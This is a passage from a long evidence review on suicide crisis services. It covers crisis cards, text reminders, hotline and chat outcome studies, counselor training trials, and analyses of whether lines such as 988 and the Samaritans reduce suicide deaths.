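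The card connected patients to junior doctors on call rather than to a dedicated crisis line, and those doctors may have had little training in telephone counseling. It is unclear what the comparison patients had been told about finding help. About half the patients in each group were referred to mental health services, so many without a card probably had somewhere to get help. The researchers counted only self-harm that led to a hospital visit, so they missed other episodes in both groups.

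There is even less evidence on younger patients. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents* reports one trial with 105 patients aged 12 to 16, some of whom had a card that let them return to a children's ward if they felt suicidal. About 6% of those with a card harmed themselves again within a year, compared with 12% of the others. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.12 to 2.04, so the card could have prevented most repeat self-harm or doubled the odds of it.

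### Reminders and repeated contact

People may lose a card or forget it, so researchers have also tested reminders. In *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention*, Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024) sent patients at three Sydney hospitals nine automated text messages over a year. The texts addressed patients by name, expressed concern, and encouraged them to phone a crisis team or helpline if they needed to.

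Over two years, patients who got the texts had 22% fewer hospital visits per person for self-harm than those who got usual care alone (95% interval 9% to 34% fewer). But almost the same share of patients came back at least once (24.1% with the texts and 25.3% without), and the first return visit did not come later with the texts.

*The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*, a study of patients with borderline personality disorder, found the same pattern. Patients with access to a hotline averaged 0.41 suicide attempts over a year, compared with 1.18 in the control group, but similar shares of the two groups made at least one attempt (28.9% with the hotline and 30.6% without). Those who attempted suicide therefore averaged about 1.4 attempts each with the hotline and 3.9 without.

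Contact might help people who have already harmed themselves to avoid doing so repeatedly. A few patients with very many episodes may also have been in the comparison groups by chance, which would raise the averages without changing how many people harmed themselves. The analysis by Stevens and colleagues treats repeat episodes as roughly independent, which is doubtful for self-harm, so their result may be less certain than the interval suggests.

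The two groups in the Sydney trial may also have differed from the start, because only patients assigned to the texts had to consent, and the researchers excluded those who refused. All four suicides were in the usual-care group, but that group was larger, and all four would fall in it by chance about one time in twelve. Calls to helplines were not among the outcomes, so the trial can't show whether the texts worked by prompting people to phone or by making them feel that someone cared.

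Programs that combine several kinds of contact have had mixed results. A trial at 23 French hospitals used green cards, phone calls and postcards after a suicide attempt, but its main analysis was inconclusive (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019, *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm*). Across 23 trials, Homan and colleagues found that brief help after an attempt lowered the odds of another by 28% (95% interval 5% to 46%). But that help ranged from crisis cards to safety planning and short courses of therapy, so the result is limited evidence about the effect of giving someone only a phone number. Programs with follow-up contacts were generally among the more effective, and they depend less on the patient's initiative. Most ED-SAFE patients completed at least one call when advisors phoned them, but few of the British patients phoned the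 number on their card.

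## What happens to people during and after a crisis-line contact?

Many people who contact a crisis line feel better by the end, and nearly all of those who later agree to an interview say it helped. About four in ten suicidal callers have suicidal thoughts again within a few weeks. Most studies had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the line caused. The best evidence that the conversation itself matters comes from a trial of counselor training.

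### Eight hotlines in 2003 and 2004

Much of the research on how callers change during calls comes from one project at eight US hotlines. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) summarized it for the national network. The full results appeared in two papers in 2007. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* covered callers the centers had classed as nonsuicidal, and *Part 2* covered suicidal callers.

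Counselors asked callers standard questions near the start of the call and again at the end. Nonsuicidal callers rated feelings such as confusion, anger, anxiety and helplessness, and suicidal callers answered questions about their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain. About two weeks later, independent interviewers phoned the callers who had agreed to a follow-up call and asked the questions again.

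| | Nonsuicidal callers | Suicidal callers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed during the call | 1,617 | 1,085 |
| Took part in the follow-up | 801 (49.5%) | 380 (35.0%) |
| Change during the call | Distress and hopelessness fell | Intent to die, hopelessness and pain fell |
| Change over the following weeks | Distress and hopelessness fell further | Hopelessness and pain fell further |
| Had suicidal thoughts since the call | 11.7% | 43.2% |

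Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), the same research group, later found in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* that callers' intent to die did not keep falling after the call. By the follow-up, 7.4% of the suicidal callers had made a suicide plan since the call and 2.9% (11 people) had made an attempt. Intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidal thoughts or behavior, which is a good reason for counselors to ask about intent again before they hang up.

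More than half of the suicidal callers had a plan when they phoned, 8% had done something to harm themselves just before, and 57.5% had attempted suicide at some point in their lives. But the study missed many of the callers at highest risk. Counselors assessed only 52.3% of eligible callers, and about a quarter of the missed callers were not assessed because their risk of suicide was high. That is roughly 650 high-risk callers, compared with the 1,085 suicidal callers in the study. The suicidal callers who took part in the follow-up were also at lower risk than those who did not.

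The project also excluded frequent callers. Mishara, Côté and Dargis report in *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* that 3% of callers to Australia's national Lifeline network make 60% of the calls. If US hotlines have a similar pattern, the project's results cover most callers but fewer than half of the calls.

Callers probably did feel better during their calls, but someone in tears may calm down within half an hour no matter who is listening. Regression to the mean would explain at least some of the further improvement over the following weeks. Callers also gave their final ratings to the counselor who had just tried to help them, so some may have overstated their improvement to be polite.

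Another finding does not depend on a comparison group. Of the 801 "nonsuicidal" callers in the follow-up, 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they phoned. Seventeen said they had not told the counselor, and eight could not remember. The other 27 said they had told the counselor, but the center had classed them as nonsuicidal and had not assessed their risk. Some callers may have misremembered. Still, the 52 were more distressed than the other callers, and a direct question would probably have identified many of them.

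### What observers heard

Researchers can listen to calls without taking part, a method called silent monitoring, so that they don't have to rely on callers' and counselors' own reports. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara's team monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US centers, as described in *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007). Their results on how callers changed come from 1,431 crisis calls.

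*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that helpers never asked half of these callers (723) about suicide. In 46% of the calls where suicidal thoughts came up, helpers did not ask about means. In 159 calls, the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a means, but helpers in only 30 of these calls asked whether an attempt was already under way.

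*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), reports that helpers fell below minimum standards in 15.6% of the monitored calls, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. In two others, the caller was in immediate danger and the helper did not start a rescue, so the researchers did.

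These findings led the national network to write its first standards for assessing suicide risk, which centers began to adopt in 2007. The standards cover the same four areas that 988 counselors assess today. Joiner and colleagues explain that one of these, the desire to die, is by itself a weak sign of immediate danger because it is common among people who phone hotlines in distress. They consider it more worrying when a caller is also capable of acting on that desire or intends to.

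Practice may have improved since then, but not everywhere. In 2014, researchers monitored 241 calls to ten California hotlines. Counselors at centers in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centers. They asked about past attempts in only 27% of calls, compared with 10% at other centers. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% between centers, so the gap may partly reflect who phoned.

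Observers have generally noticed improvement in fewer than half of calls, and in even fewer when they rated suicidal urgency. The table combines four monitoring studies, including an older one by Mishara and Daigle, *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*.

| Calls | What observers judged | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 US centers, 1,431 calls | Caller less helpless and more resourceful | 49% |
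| | Caller more hopeful | 40% |
| Ten California centers, 241 calls | Caller less distressed | 43% |
| Two suicide prevention centers, 617 calls | Suicidal urgency lower | 27% |
| | Depressed mood lower | 14% |
| Quebec centers, 1,206 calls | Suicidal urgency lower | 16% |
| | Suicidal urgency higher | 8% |

These figures may be too pessimistic. A caller can feel relief that an observer cannot hear. The Quebec study rated urgency from 1 (thoughts of suicide with no plan) to 7 (a decision to die within 24 hours, with a means at hand), and a caller who starts near the bottom of the scale has little room to improve. Some of the increases may also reflect disclosure, because a caller who reveals a plan halfway through the call will seem more suicidal than at the start.

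In the 14-center study, callers improved more when the helper was supportive, made good contact and worked through problems with them. Empathy and respect were also associated with better outcomes, but active listening was not. The study defined active listening as a set of techniques, which a helper can use without making the caller feel understood, so this result does not mean that listening is useless.

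Correlations of this kind may also reflect the caller's effect on the helper, since it is easier to be warm and to solve problems with a caller who responds well. In Quebec, suicidal urgency rose in 5.4% of calls with helpers who had at least 140 hours of experience and in 12.2% of calls with newer ones. Practice may make helpers better, or the less able ones may leave before they reach 140 hours. Whether helpers were paid or volunteers made no significant difference in Quebec.

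### Does training counselors change the outcome?

A randomized trial can separate the effect of the counselor from the effect of the caller. The one large trial of this kind tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course in helping suicidal people, at centers in the national network. The centers trained their counselors at different times, in random order, so researchers could compare trained counselors with those still waiting for the course. *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (2013) reports that silent monitors listened to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centers in 2008 and 2009.

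Callers improved more with the trained counselors:

| Caller by the end of the call | Odds ratio, ASIST compared with no ASIST (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 (1.39 to 2.18) |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 (1.18 to 1.82) |
| More hopeful | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.77) |
| Less depressed | 1.31 (1.01 to 1.71) |

If 30 of every 100 callers to untrained counselors sounded less suicidal by the end of the call, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 43 of every 100 callers to trained counselors did. The results for hope and depression are less certain because their intervals come close to 1.

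The training changed only a few of the things counselors did. Trained counselors more often explored callers' reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, talked more about friends and relatives who could help, and kept callers on the phone longer, according to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center. They were no more likely to show empathy, build rapport, or ask about suicide plans and past attempts. The extra improvement therefore did not come from a more thorough risk assessment. It may have come from talking about reasons to live, or from having more time to talk.

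If a few days of extra training for counselors can change how callers sound at the end of a call, callers are not just calming down by themselves. This trial is therefore more informative than any before-and-after comparison. But every caller in it reached a counselor, so it can't show how an ordinary call compares with no call. It also measured only what monitors could hear during the call, and a monitor who recognized ASIST techniques might have expected the caller to improve.

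### What suicidal callers say two weeks later

For a 2025 paper, Gould and colleagues asked 437 suicidal adults what the line had done for them. The callers had phoned one of 12 centers between April 2020 and August 2021, before the line switched to the number 988. The researchers chose the centers to represent the network by region and size. The government funded the study through Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the line and employs one of the authors.

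At the end of the call, counselors asked 1,169 callers whether researchers could contact them, and 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 of these, mostly at random within centers, and found 22 ineligible, usually because the caller denied having been suicidal. Of the remaining 620, they interviewed 437 and could not reach 141, and the other 42 declined. The interviews took place 13 days after the call on average, and participants received $50.

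| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the call help you? | A lot | 71.7% |
| | A little | 26.0% |
| | Neither helped nor hurt | 1.6% |
| | Made things a little worse | 0.7% |
| To what extent did it stop you from killing yourself? | A lot | 69.6% |
| | A little | 18.5% |
| | Not at all | 1.6% |
| | Not relevant, no risk of acting | 10.1% |
| Any thoughts of killing yourself since? | Yes | 40.8% |

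Suicidal thoughts returned more often in callers who had been in greater danger. They returned in 51.6% of those who had been "extremely likely" to act on them when they phoned, compared with 27.9% of those who had been "not at all likely" to. They also returned more often in people already in treatment (50.3%, compared with 32.6% of the others), probably because people in treatment tend to have longer-lasting problems. Callers in greater danger and those in treatment were no less likely than others to say the call had helped.

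Callers most valued the counselor's manner and having a plan for any future suicidal crisis. They gave counselors an average of 13.9 out of 15 for making them feel welcome, heard and less alone, and callers who gave higher scores were more likely to say the call had helped a lot. The same was true of scores for solving problems together and for dealing with safety. Two-thirds of callers remembered making a plan, and 76.6% of these said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59.0% of callers who had made no plan. Receiving a referral to mental health care made no difference to any of the callers' answers.

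Callers rated the counselor and the outcome in the same interview, so general gratitude would raise both ratings. Gould and colleagues point out that callers who rated their counselor highly were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call, which gratitude alone would not explain. But a person who feels better two weeks later may remember the call more favorably. Callers with future plans, by contrast, had suicidal thoughts about as often as those without them.

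Only 42.9% of Asian callers said the call had helped a lot, compared with about 70% or more in the other groups. But the study included just 21 Asian callers, and it took place during the pandemic, when many Asian Americans faced hostility that a phone call could do little about.

### Can callers know that a call kept them alive?

When asked how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 88.1% of the callers answered "a lot" or "a little", but this figure is easy to misread.

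The 88% figure can't literally be the share of suicidal people who would have died without the contact. The 988 line now receives around 700,000 contacts a month. If only one in 20 came from a different suicidal person, and 88% of these people would otherwise have died, the line would be preventing about 370,000 suicides a year, more than seven times the number that occur in the United States.

The callers' other answers also suggest that many who said the call had stopped them meant that it had moved them further from suicide. When they phoned, 111 callers were "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts. But in the whole study, only 44 callers said the question about being stopped was not relevant to them, seven answered "not at all", and three gave no answer. So at least 57 of the 111 must have said that the call stopped them from doing something they had not been at all likely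 to do. The answer "a little" is also odd if taken literally, because a call either prevents a death or does not.

Callers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2003–04 project, interviewers asked callers how the call had been helpful. About 39% of the suicidal callers mentioned being able to talk to someone who listened. Only 44 of the 380 (11.6%) said without prompting that the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves, according to Joiner and colleagues, while Kalafat and colleagues give the figure as 14%. People answering an open question may not think to mention everything they believe, but asking them directly makes them more likely to agree. The share who sincerely believe that the call saved them is probably somewhere between 12% and 88%, a range too wide to be very useful.

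Selection alone cannot account for the high figure. About 77% of the callers whom counselors approached agreed to be contacted, and 70% of the eligible callers in the sample completed the interview. If everyone else they approached had said the call did not stop them, the figure would still be about 48%. However, this calculation leaves out callers whom counselors never approached, including everyone who needed emergency services.

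The main problem is that callers can't know what they would have done without the call, and a larger response would not solve it. Suppose Sam phones on his worst night, feels calmer, and is alive two weeks later. He may credit the counselor, but he has also survived bad nights when he phoned nobody. His account would be much stronger evidence if the counselor had persuaded him to stop an attempt already under way, but only two of the 437 callers were in that position.

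Three of the callers interviewed said the call had made things worse, so obvious harm seems rare among people willing to be interviewed. The interviews also give counselors a reason to help callers plan for the next crisis, but a trial would be needed to show whether planning helps.

### Who takes up a referral

Counselors often refer callers to mental health care, but many callers don't go. In the 2003–04 project, the 35% of suicidal callers mentioned earlier who made or kept an appointment include some who had only booked one. Of the 151 suicidal callers with a new mental health referral, 34 (22.5%) had seen someone.

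A later study, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal and 278 nonsuicidal callers to 16 centers in 2006 and 2007, on average two weeks after the call. About half of the callers with a mental health referral had since used a mental health service, though nearly a third of these users went somewhere other than where the counselor suggested.

That average combines two groups with very different rates. Among suicidal callers with a referral, 77.9% of those already in treatment used a service after the call, compared with 24.1% of those who were not. Many of those already in treatment would have seen their therapist anyway, so the 24.1% figure is a better guide to what a referral does for someone like Sam, who has no therapist. Even some callers who were not in treatment might have sought care without the line's help. When the counselor suggested a new provider, 14.3%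 of suicidal callers followed that particular suggestion, compared with 68.1% when the counselor referred them back to a current or former provider.

More than half of those who didn't go gave reasons based on how they saw their problem, for example that it would pass or that they could handle it alone. About a third mentioned money or insurance, and suicidal callers did so more often than other callers (41.2% vs. 23.2%). Roughly a third distrusted mental health services, had had a bad experience with them, or feared the stigma. Neither depression nor the severity of suicide risk predicted who went.

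Veterans take up referrals far more often. One study in the review by Hoffberg and colleagues matched Veterans Crisis Line records with medical records for 13,444 callers who received a referral in 2010. Within a week, 91% of those who had used veterans' health care before had come in for care, as had 71% of those who had not. Few outcomes in this field are as reliable, because the study used records rather than callers' memories.

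Unlike most centers, the veterans' line can pass a caller to a suicide prevention coordinator in the same health system, which nine in ten of these callers had already used in the past five years. Veterans who accept a referral may also want treatment more than other callers do. Still, the contrast suggests that it matters a great deal whether staff at the next service expect the caller.

### When the line calls back

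Because suicidal thoughts often return, some centers follow up with callers. The federal government began funding this follow-up in 2008. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the program using data on 550 callers who received follow-up from 41 counselors at six centers.

Of the callers interviewed, 80% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. These answers have the same weakness as those about the first call, and may be weaker still because callers had by then dealt with the center several times and may have felt loyal to it. Everyone in the study had received follow-up, so the study had no comparison group.

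Callers at higher risk and those with a past suicide attempt were more likely to credit the follow-up with saving them. This hints that follow-up helps the people who need it most, since gratitude alone would not obviously rise with risk. But it is only weak evidence, because people at higher risk also have more reason to believe that something saved them. The ED-SAFE study described earlier, in which advisors phoned emergency patients over a year, is better evidence that repeated calls can reduce attempts, although those patients had not contacted a crisis line.

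### Chat and text

Text has become a large part of the service much faster than researchers have studied it. Shortly before 988 launched, the line received over 100,000 calls, 23,000 chats and 2,700 texts a month (National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, 2022). Since the launch, it has averaged more than 90,000 texts a month. Text has the least evidence behind it of the forms of help the line offers, which matters for someone like Sam, who might prefer texting to talking.

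Gould and colleagues summarize two earlier evaluations, one of the Lifeline's chat service and one of Crisis Text Line, a separate US service. In both, nearly half of suicidal users said they were less suicidal at the end of the conversation. Their ratings of how helpful it was look worse for chat than for calls:

| Service | Who answered | How researchers asked | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
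| Lifeline calls | Suicidal callers | Interview | 98% |
| Veterans Crisis Line | Users referred to a suicide prevention team | Interview | 82% |
| Crisis Text Line | All texters | Automated survey | Nearly 90% |
| Lifeline chat | Suicidal users | Automated survey | 67% |

The difference between calls and chat may have little to do with the quality of help, because people find it harder to tell an interviewer that a service was useless than to tick a box saying so on a screen. Chat users may also be younger or in a different state of mind. If the interviews make calls look better than they are, the chat figure may be more accurate.

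Low response rates are a particular problem for automated surveys, because people who leave a conversation angry or in despair are unlikely to fill one in. Suppose a fifth of texters answer a survey, and 90% of those who answer found the conversation helpful. The true share among all texters could be anything from 18%, if nobody else found it helpful, to 98%, if everyone else did. Collecting more responses at the same response rate would not narrow that range.

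Researchers can partly avoid this by reading the conversations, but these may not contain the information they need. A Dutch team examined 526 chats from 2013 with a suicide prevention helpline. In 64% of them, the team could not tell whether the person's ambivalence about suicide had changed. In the other 189 chats, it had improved in 18, worsened in 15 and stayed the same in 156. About 20% of all visitors seemed to feel better by the end of the chat, and 33% did not.

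A later study of chat users in the Netherlands was more encouraging. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) reports that suicidal thoughts eased among 756 visitors, based on questionnaires before and after the chat. These were the visitors' own ratings, so they are open to the same doubts as callers' ratings.

The people with the most severe problems may benefit least from a text conversation. Crisis Text Line users with high scores for depression, anxiety or isolation were less likely than others to feel more hopeful afterwards, and more likely to feel worse. Some may have been getting worse before they texted. People at higher risk valued follow-up calls more than others did, so texters with severe problems may need repeated contact rather than a single conversation.

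### How good is the research?

Hoffberg and colleagues searched for every study published between 1990 and May 2018 that measured whether crisis lines work. They found 33 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. About half measured nothing after the contact ended. Only three dealt with chat, and none with text messaging.

Many of the studies left out the people at highest risk, approached callers inconsistently, used unvalidated questions, or lost most participants before the follow-up. The Quebec study, for example, had follow-up data for just 8.7% of the original callers. The only study with a low risk of bias compared suicide deaths among older users and non-users of a helpline in Hong Kong. It could not show whether the line prevented deaths, because the users were at higher risk to begin with.

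Two of the 33 studies were randomized trials. One was the ASIST trial, which the reviewers rated at moderate risk of bias. The other tested programs for relatives and friends who had phoned about a suicidal man. These callers reported that the men attempted suicide less often afterwards, but the paper contained numerical errors, many participants dropped out, and the researchers abandoned one of the programs because too few families took part.

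Hoffberg and colleagues conclude that high-quality evidence of effectiveness "is lacking", yet they support continuing and expanding crisis lines. These positions are compatible because people in distress need somewhere to turn at night, and the studies give little sign that calls commonly do harm. Those are reasons to offer the service while testing it, but the review is not proof that the service works.

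*Outcomes Used for the Evaluation of Mental Health Helplines* (2024), a newer review of 18 studies found in a search at the end of 2022, describes much the same problems. Most outcomes were the opinions of callers or staff, and researchers did not agree on what a helpline should achieve. The review also notes that anonymity makes it hard to follow callers over time, although it may be one reason they feel able to call. The veterans' study shows that when callers give their names, researchers can check their health records without having to contact them again. When callers stay anonymous, researchers usually can't measure anything that happens after the conversation ends.

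## Do crisis lines reduce suicides?

Nobody has shown convincingly that crisis lines reduce suicides. Suicides among young Americans have fallen since 988 launched in 2022, but other causes probably explain much of the fall. A study that compared states found no effect of added crisis-line capacity on deaths. Crisis lines could still be preventing a few percent of suicides. That benefit would be worth having, but it would be very hard to detect.

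### Comparing towns and years

Suicidal distress fell after calls in all nine studies of phone lines in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, but most callers would have survived anyway, so this is weak evidence on whether the lines prevent deaths. A randomized trial that counted deaths would need too many people to be practical. Researchers therefore compare places with and without a crisis line, or the same place before and after a line opens.

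Comparing places with and without a crisis line can mislead because charities and governments tend to open services where the need is greatest, so places with a line may have more suicides even if the line works. Comparing suicide rates before and after a line opens can also mislead. Rates rise and fall for many other reasons, so a fall after the opening may be unrelated to the line.

It helps to combine the two comparisons. Suppose two towns have these suicide rates per 100,000 people:

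| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Town that opens a crisis line | 14 | 12 |
| Town with no crisis line | 10 | 9 |

The line's apparent effect is a reduction in suicides of about 5%. The rate in the first town fell by 14%, to 12, but the rate in the second town fell by 10% without a line. A 10% fall would have brought the first town's rate to 12.6, so only the difference between 12.6 and 12 can be credited to the line. Looking only at the first town would credit the line with the full 14%, and comparing only the later rates would suggest that it did harm, because the first town's rate was still the higher of the two.

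This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the line, the first town's rate would have changed in the same proportion as the second's. That assumption fails if, for example, the first town opened its line in response to an unusually bad year, because its rate would probably have fallen back anyway.

A crisis line can directly prevent suicides only among people who contact it, which limits how large an effect to expect. If 10% of those who would otherwise die by suicide contact the line, and it keeps a quarter of them alive, suicides fall by 2.5%. Few people seem to think of calling. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* describes a survey of adults under 50 by Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University. Most respondents did not mention 988 as a source of support, and far more named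 generative AI than 988. Anyone who claims that a line cut suicides by much more than a few percent has to explain how it reached so many of the people who would have died.

### The Samaritans dispute

The Samaritans are a British charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress. In 1968 Christopher Bagley compared 15 towns that had a Samaritans branch with similar towns that had none, and linked the branches to a significant reduction in suicide.

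Suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, while the Samaritans were expanding. Most of the fall probably happened because a common means of suicide was disappearing from British homes over the same years, for unrelated reasons. Bagley's design partly controls for this because the change affected towns with and without branches, though not necessarily at the same time.

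Bagley's result depends on how similar the towns were. Suicide rates vary with factors such as the population's age and how many people live alone, so a poor match on these can look like an effect of the branch. In *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?* (1978), Jennings, Barraclough and Moss repeated the comparison using four ways of choosing control towns, all of which they considered better than Bagley's. They found no statistically significant differences and wrote that the scientific case for the Samaritans' effect was "seriously weakened". They had published an earlier controlled study in *The Lancet* in 1977, and Bagley replied there the same year.

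Jennings and colleagues undermined Bagley's claim, but they did not show that the Samaritans prevented no suicides. Suppose researchers study 15 towns of 100,000 people, each with ten suicides a year, for five years. That gives 750 deaths, and in a comparison with 15 similar towns the 95% interval would extend by about

1.96 × √(1/750 + 1/750) ≈ 0.10

or 10% in either direction. Real differences between the towns would make it wider still. A reduction of 2.5% would be invisible in such a study.

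### Suicide prevention centers in the United States

*An Analysis of the Effects of Suicide Prevention Facilities on Suicide Rates in the United States* (Miller, Coombs and colleagues, 1984) compared American counties with and without suicide prevention centers. It linked the centers to fewer suicides in one group, young white women, and found the same association in data from another period.

An effect in only one group out of many could easily be due to chance. This one is more credible than most because young white women were also the centers' most frequent callers, and a real effect should appear first among the people who call. But young women account for a small share of suicides, so an effect limited to them would barely change the total.

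### A song named after the hotline

In 2017 the rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song named after the national hotline's number at the time. It reached the top three of the US singles chart, according to a 2021 NHPR report. John Draper, who ran the hotline, noticed a surge in calls and took the data to researchers.

The result was a 2021 paper in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, including Draper. They used an interrupted time series, which suits events that affect a whole country at once and leave no unaffected towns for comparison. Researchers fit a statistical model to the trend and seasonal pattern in past data, then compare its forecast with what happened.

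Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues examined the 34 days when the song got the most attention, around its release and two televised award shows. The hotline received 9,915 (6.9%) more calls than expected. There were 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides than expected, with a 95% interval from 36 to 453 fewer.

The study's main strength is its timing, because a slow change in the economy or in health care would not produce brief dips in suicides that coincide with a song's publicity. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Association of the Song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* calls the study well designed but cautions that it does not establish causality. The interval also comes close to zero, so chance could have contributed a good deal.

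If the song did prevent suicides, the extra calls can't account for many of them. There was one fewer suicide for every 40 extra calls, so if the calls explained the whole decrease, about 2.5% of the extra callers would otherwise have died within weeks. By comparison, 3.9% of psychiatric patients who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over years of follow-up. Even at the lower end of the interval, with 36 fewer suicides, one in 275 extra callers would otherwise have died within weeks.

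The song's message is a more plausible explanation. The lyrics follow a conversation between a suicidal caller and a hotline counselor, and by the end the caller wants to live. A listener could take hope from that without calling a hotline. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, quoted in the American Psychiatric Association's *Study Asks*, stress the value of stories about seeking help and getting through a crisis. The study is therefore better evidence for telling such stories than for answering more calls.

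### Suicides since 988 launched

In July 2022 the hotline's ten-digit number became 988, and the government spent more than $1.5 billion to expand crisis centers and their staff. Vishal Patel and two colleagues estimated the effect on suicides in a research letter in JAMA in April 2026, which AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes. They used the same kind of forecast as the song study, based on US death records from 1999 until the launch. The model predicted 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 from July 2022 to December 2024, and there were 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer.

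| Group | Suicides compared with forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | 11.0% fewer (8.7% to 13.1%) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146.2%) | 18.2% fewer (15.2% to 21.1%) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls rose least (by 23.6%) | 10.6% fewer (7.9% to 13.2%) |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | 4.5% fewer (1.8% to 7.1%) |

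The gap of 4,372 deaths is too large to be due to chance. The suicide rate in this age group also fell, so the gap isn't only the result of a pessimistic forecast. According to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), the rate rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then dropped to about 15. It is unclear how much of that drop 988 caused.

Patel and his colleagues ran several checks. Deaths from cancer did not change significantly, so a general problem with the death records is unlikely. Suicides among young people in England, which had no similar change to its crisis lines, did not fall in the same way. That counts against a shared cause, though England is only one country and the United States may have had causes of its own. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the forecast data. Patel told Scientific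 American that this suggests the fall in suicides was more than a return to pre-pandemic levels.

Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the researchers first examined all ages together, and that they saw the large fall only after splitting the data by age. This is less worrying than most subgroup findings because young adults use 988 the most and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the 4,372 deaths equal only 3% to 4% of all US suicides in the period, so even if 988 prevented all of them, it reduced the national total only modestly.

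The results for older adults suggest that 988 does not account for the whole gap between forecast and actual suicides among young adults. People over 65 are less likely to use the line, but their suicides were also below the forecast, by 4.5%. If 988 had no effect on older adults, something else was lowering suicide rates. Subtracting that 4.5% from the young adults' 11.0% would leave 6.5%, or about 2,600 deaths.

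Suicides fell further below forecast in states where calls rose more, which seems to favor 988. But they were also 10.6% below forecast in states where calls hardly rose. A straight line through the two groups of states implies that a state with no increase in calls would still have had about 9% fewer suicides than forecast.

The other 30 states fit the pattern badly. The ten states with the largest increases in calls, which include New York and Virginia, have about a sixth of the US population. The ten with the smallest, which include Texas and Illinois, have a little over a fifth. For the national figure to be 11.0%, suicides in the remaining states must have fallen by only about 9%, less than in the states where calls rose least. If calls were causing the fall, the fall in these 30 states should have been between those in the other two groups. This estimate is rough because each figure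 in the table comes from a separate forecast.

States also differ in other ways. Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American that uptake of 988 varies "in ways that are unlikely to be random", and that states with high uptake may be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Patel and his colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their design can't establish cause. Patel went further in comments to the Associated Press, saying that the findings suggest the investment "has translated into measurable reductions" in young adults' suicides (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*).

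To cause an 11% reduction by itself, the line would also have had to reach an implausibly large share of the young people at risk. If contacting 988 saves a quarter of the callers who would otherwise die, then 44% of the young people who would have died must have contacted it because of the 2022 changes. Publicity about 988 might have helped some people who never called, as the song may have done, but the line itself probably caused less than half of the fall.

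### More capacity and more money

*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of 988 from the effects of other national changes. Before the launch, centers in some states left many calls unanswered. These states had the most to gain from the new funding, so if extra capacity saves lives, suicides should have fallen further there than in states that were already answering more of their calls.

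As capacity improved, states with larger gaps answered more calls and a larger share of them, but Hansen and colleagues found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths. They write that their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run. Measures of the population's mental health did not significantly improve either.

This is a better test than the comparison by call volume, because the capacity gaps existed before 988 and so don't depend on how actively each state promoted it. But it tests only the effect of answering more calls locally, which is narrower than the effect of having a crisis line. Backup centers took many of the calls that local centers missed, so many callers in states with large gaps already reached a counselor. The design also can't detect a benefit that was equal in all states, such as any from having a number that is easy to remember.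 So Patel's result could be partly right even though answering more calls locally made no difference to deaths.

*Lives on the Line* (2025), an undergraduate thesis by Zhu, used monthly data from July 2021 to December 2023 to study state funding for 988 centers. By the end of that period, 28 states had passed laws to fund their centers. Call volume rose by 4.3% after these laws, but suicides did not fall significantly. Each extra dollar of funding per resident was associated with 6.4% more calls and 0.5% fewer suicides.

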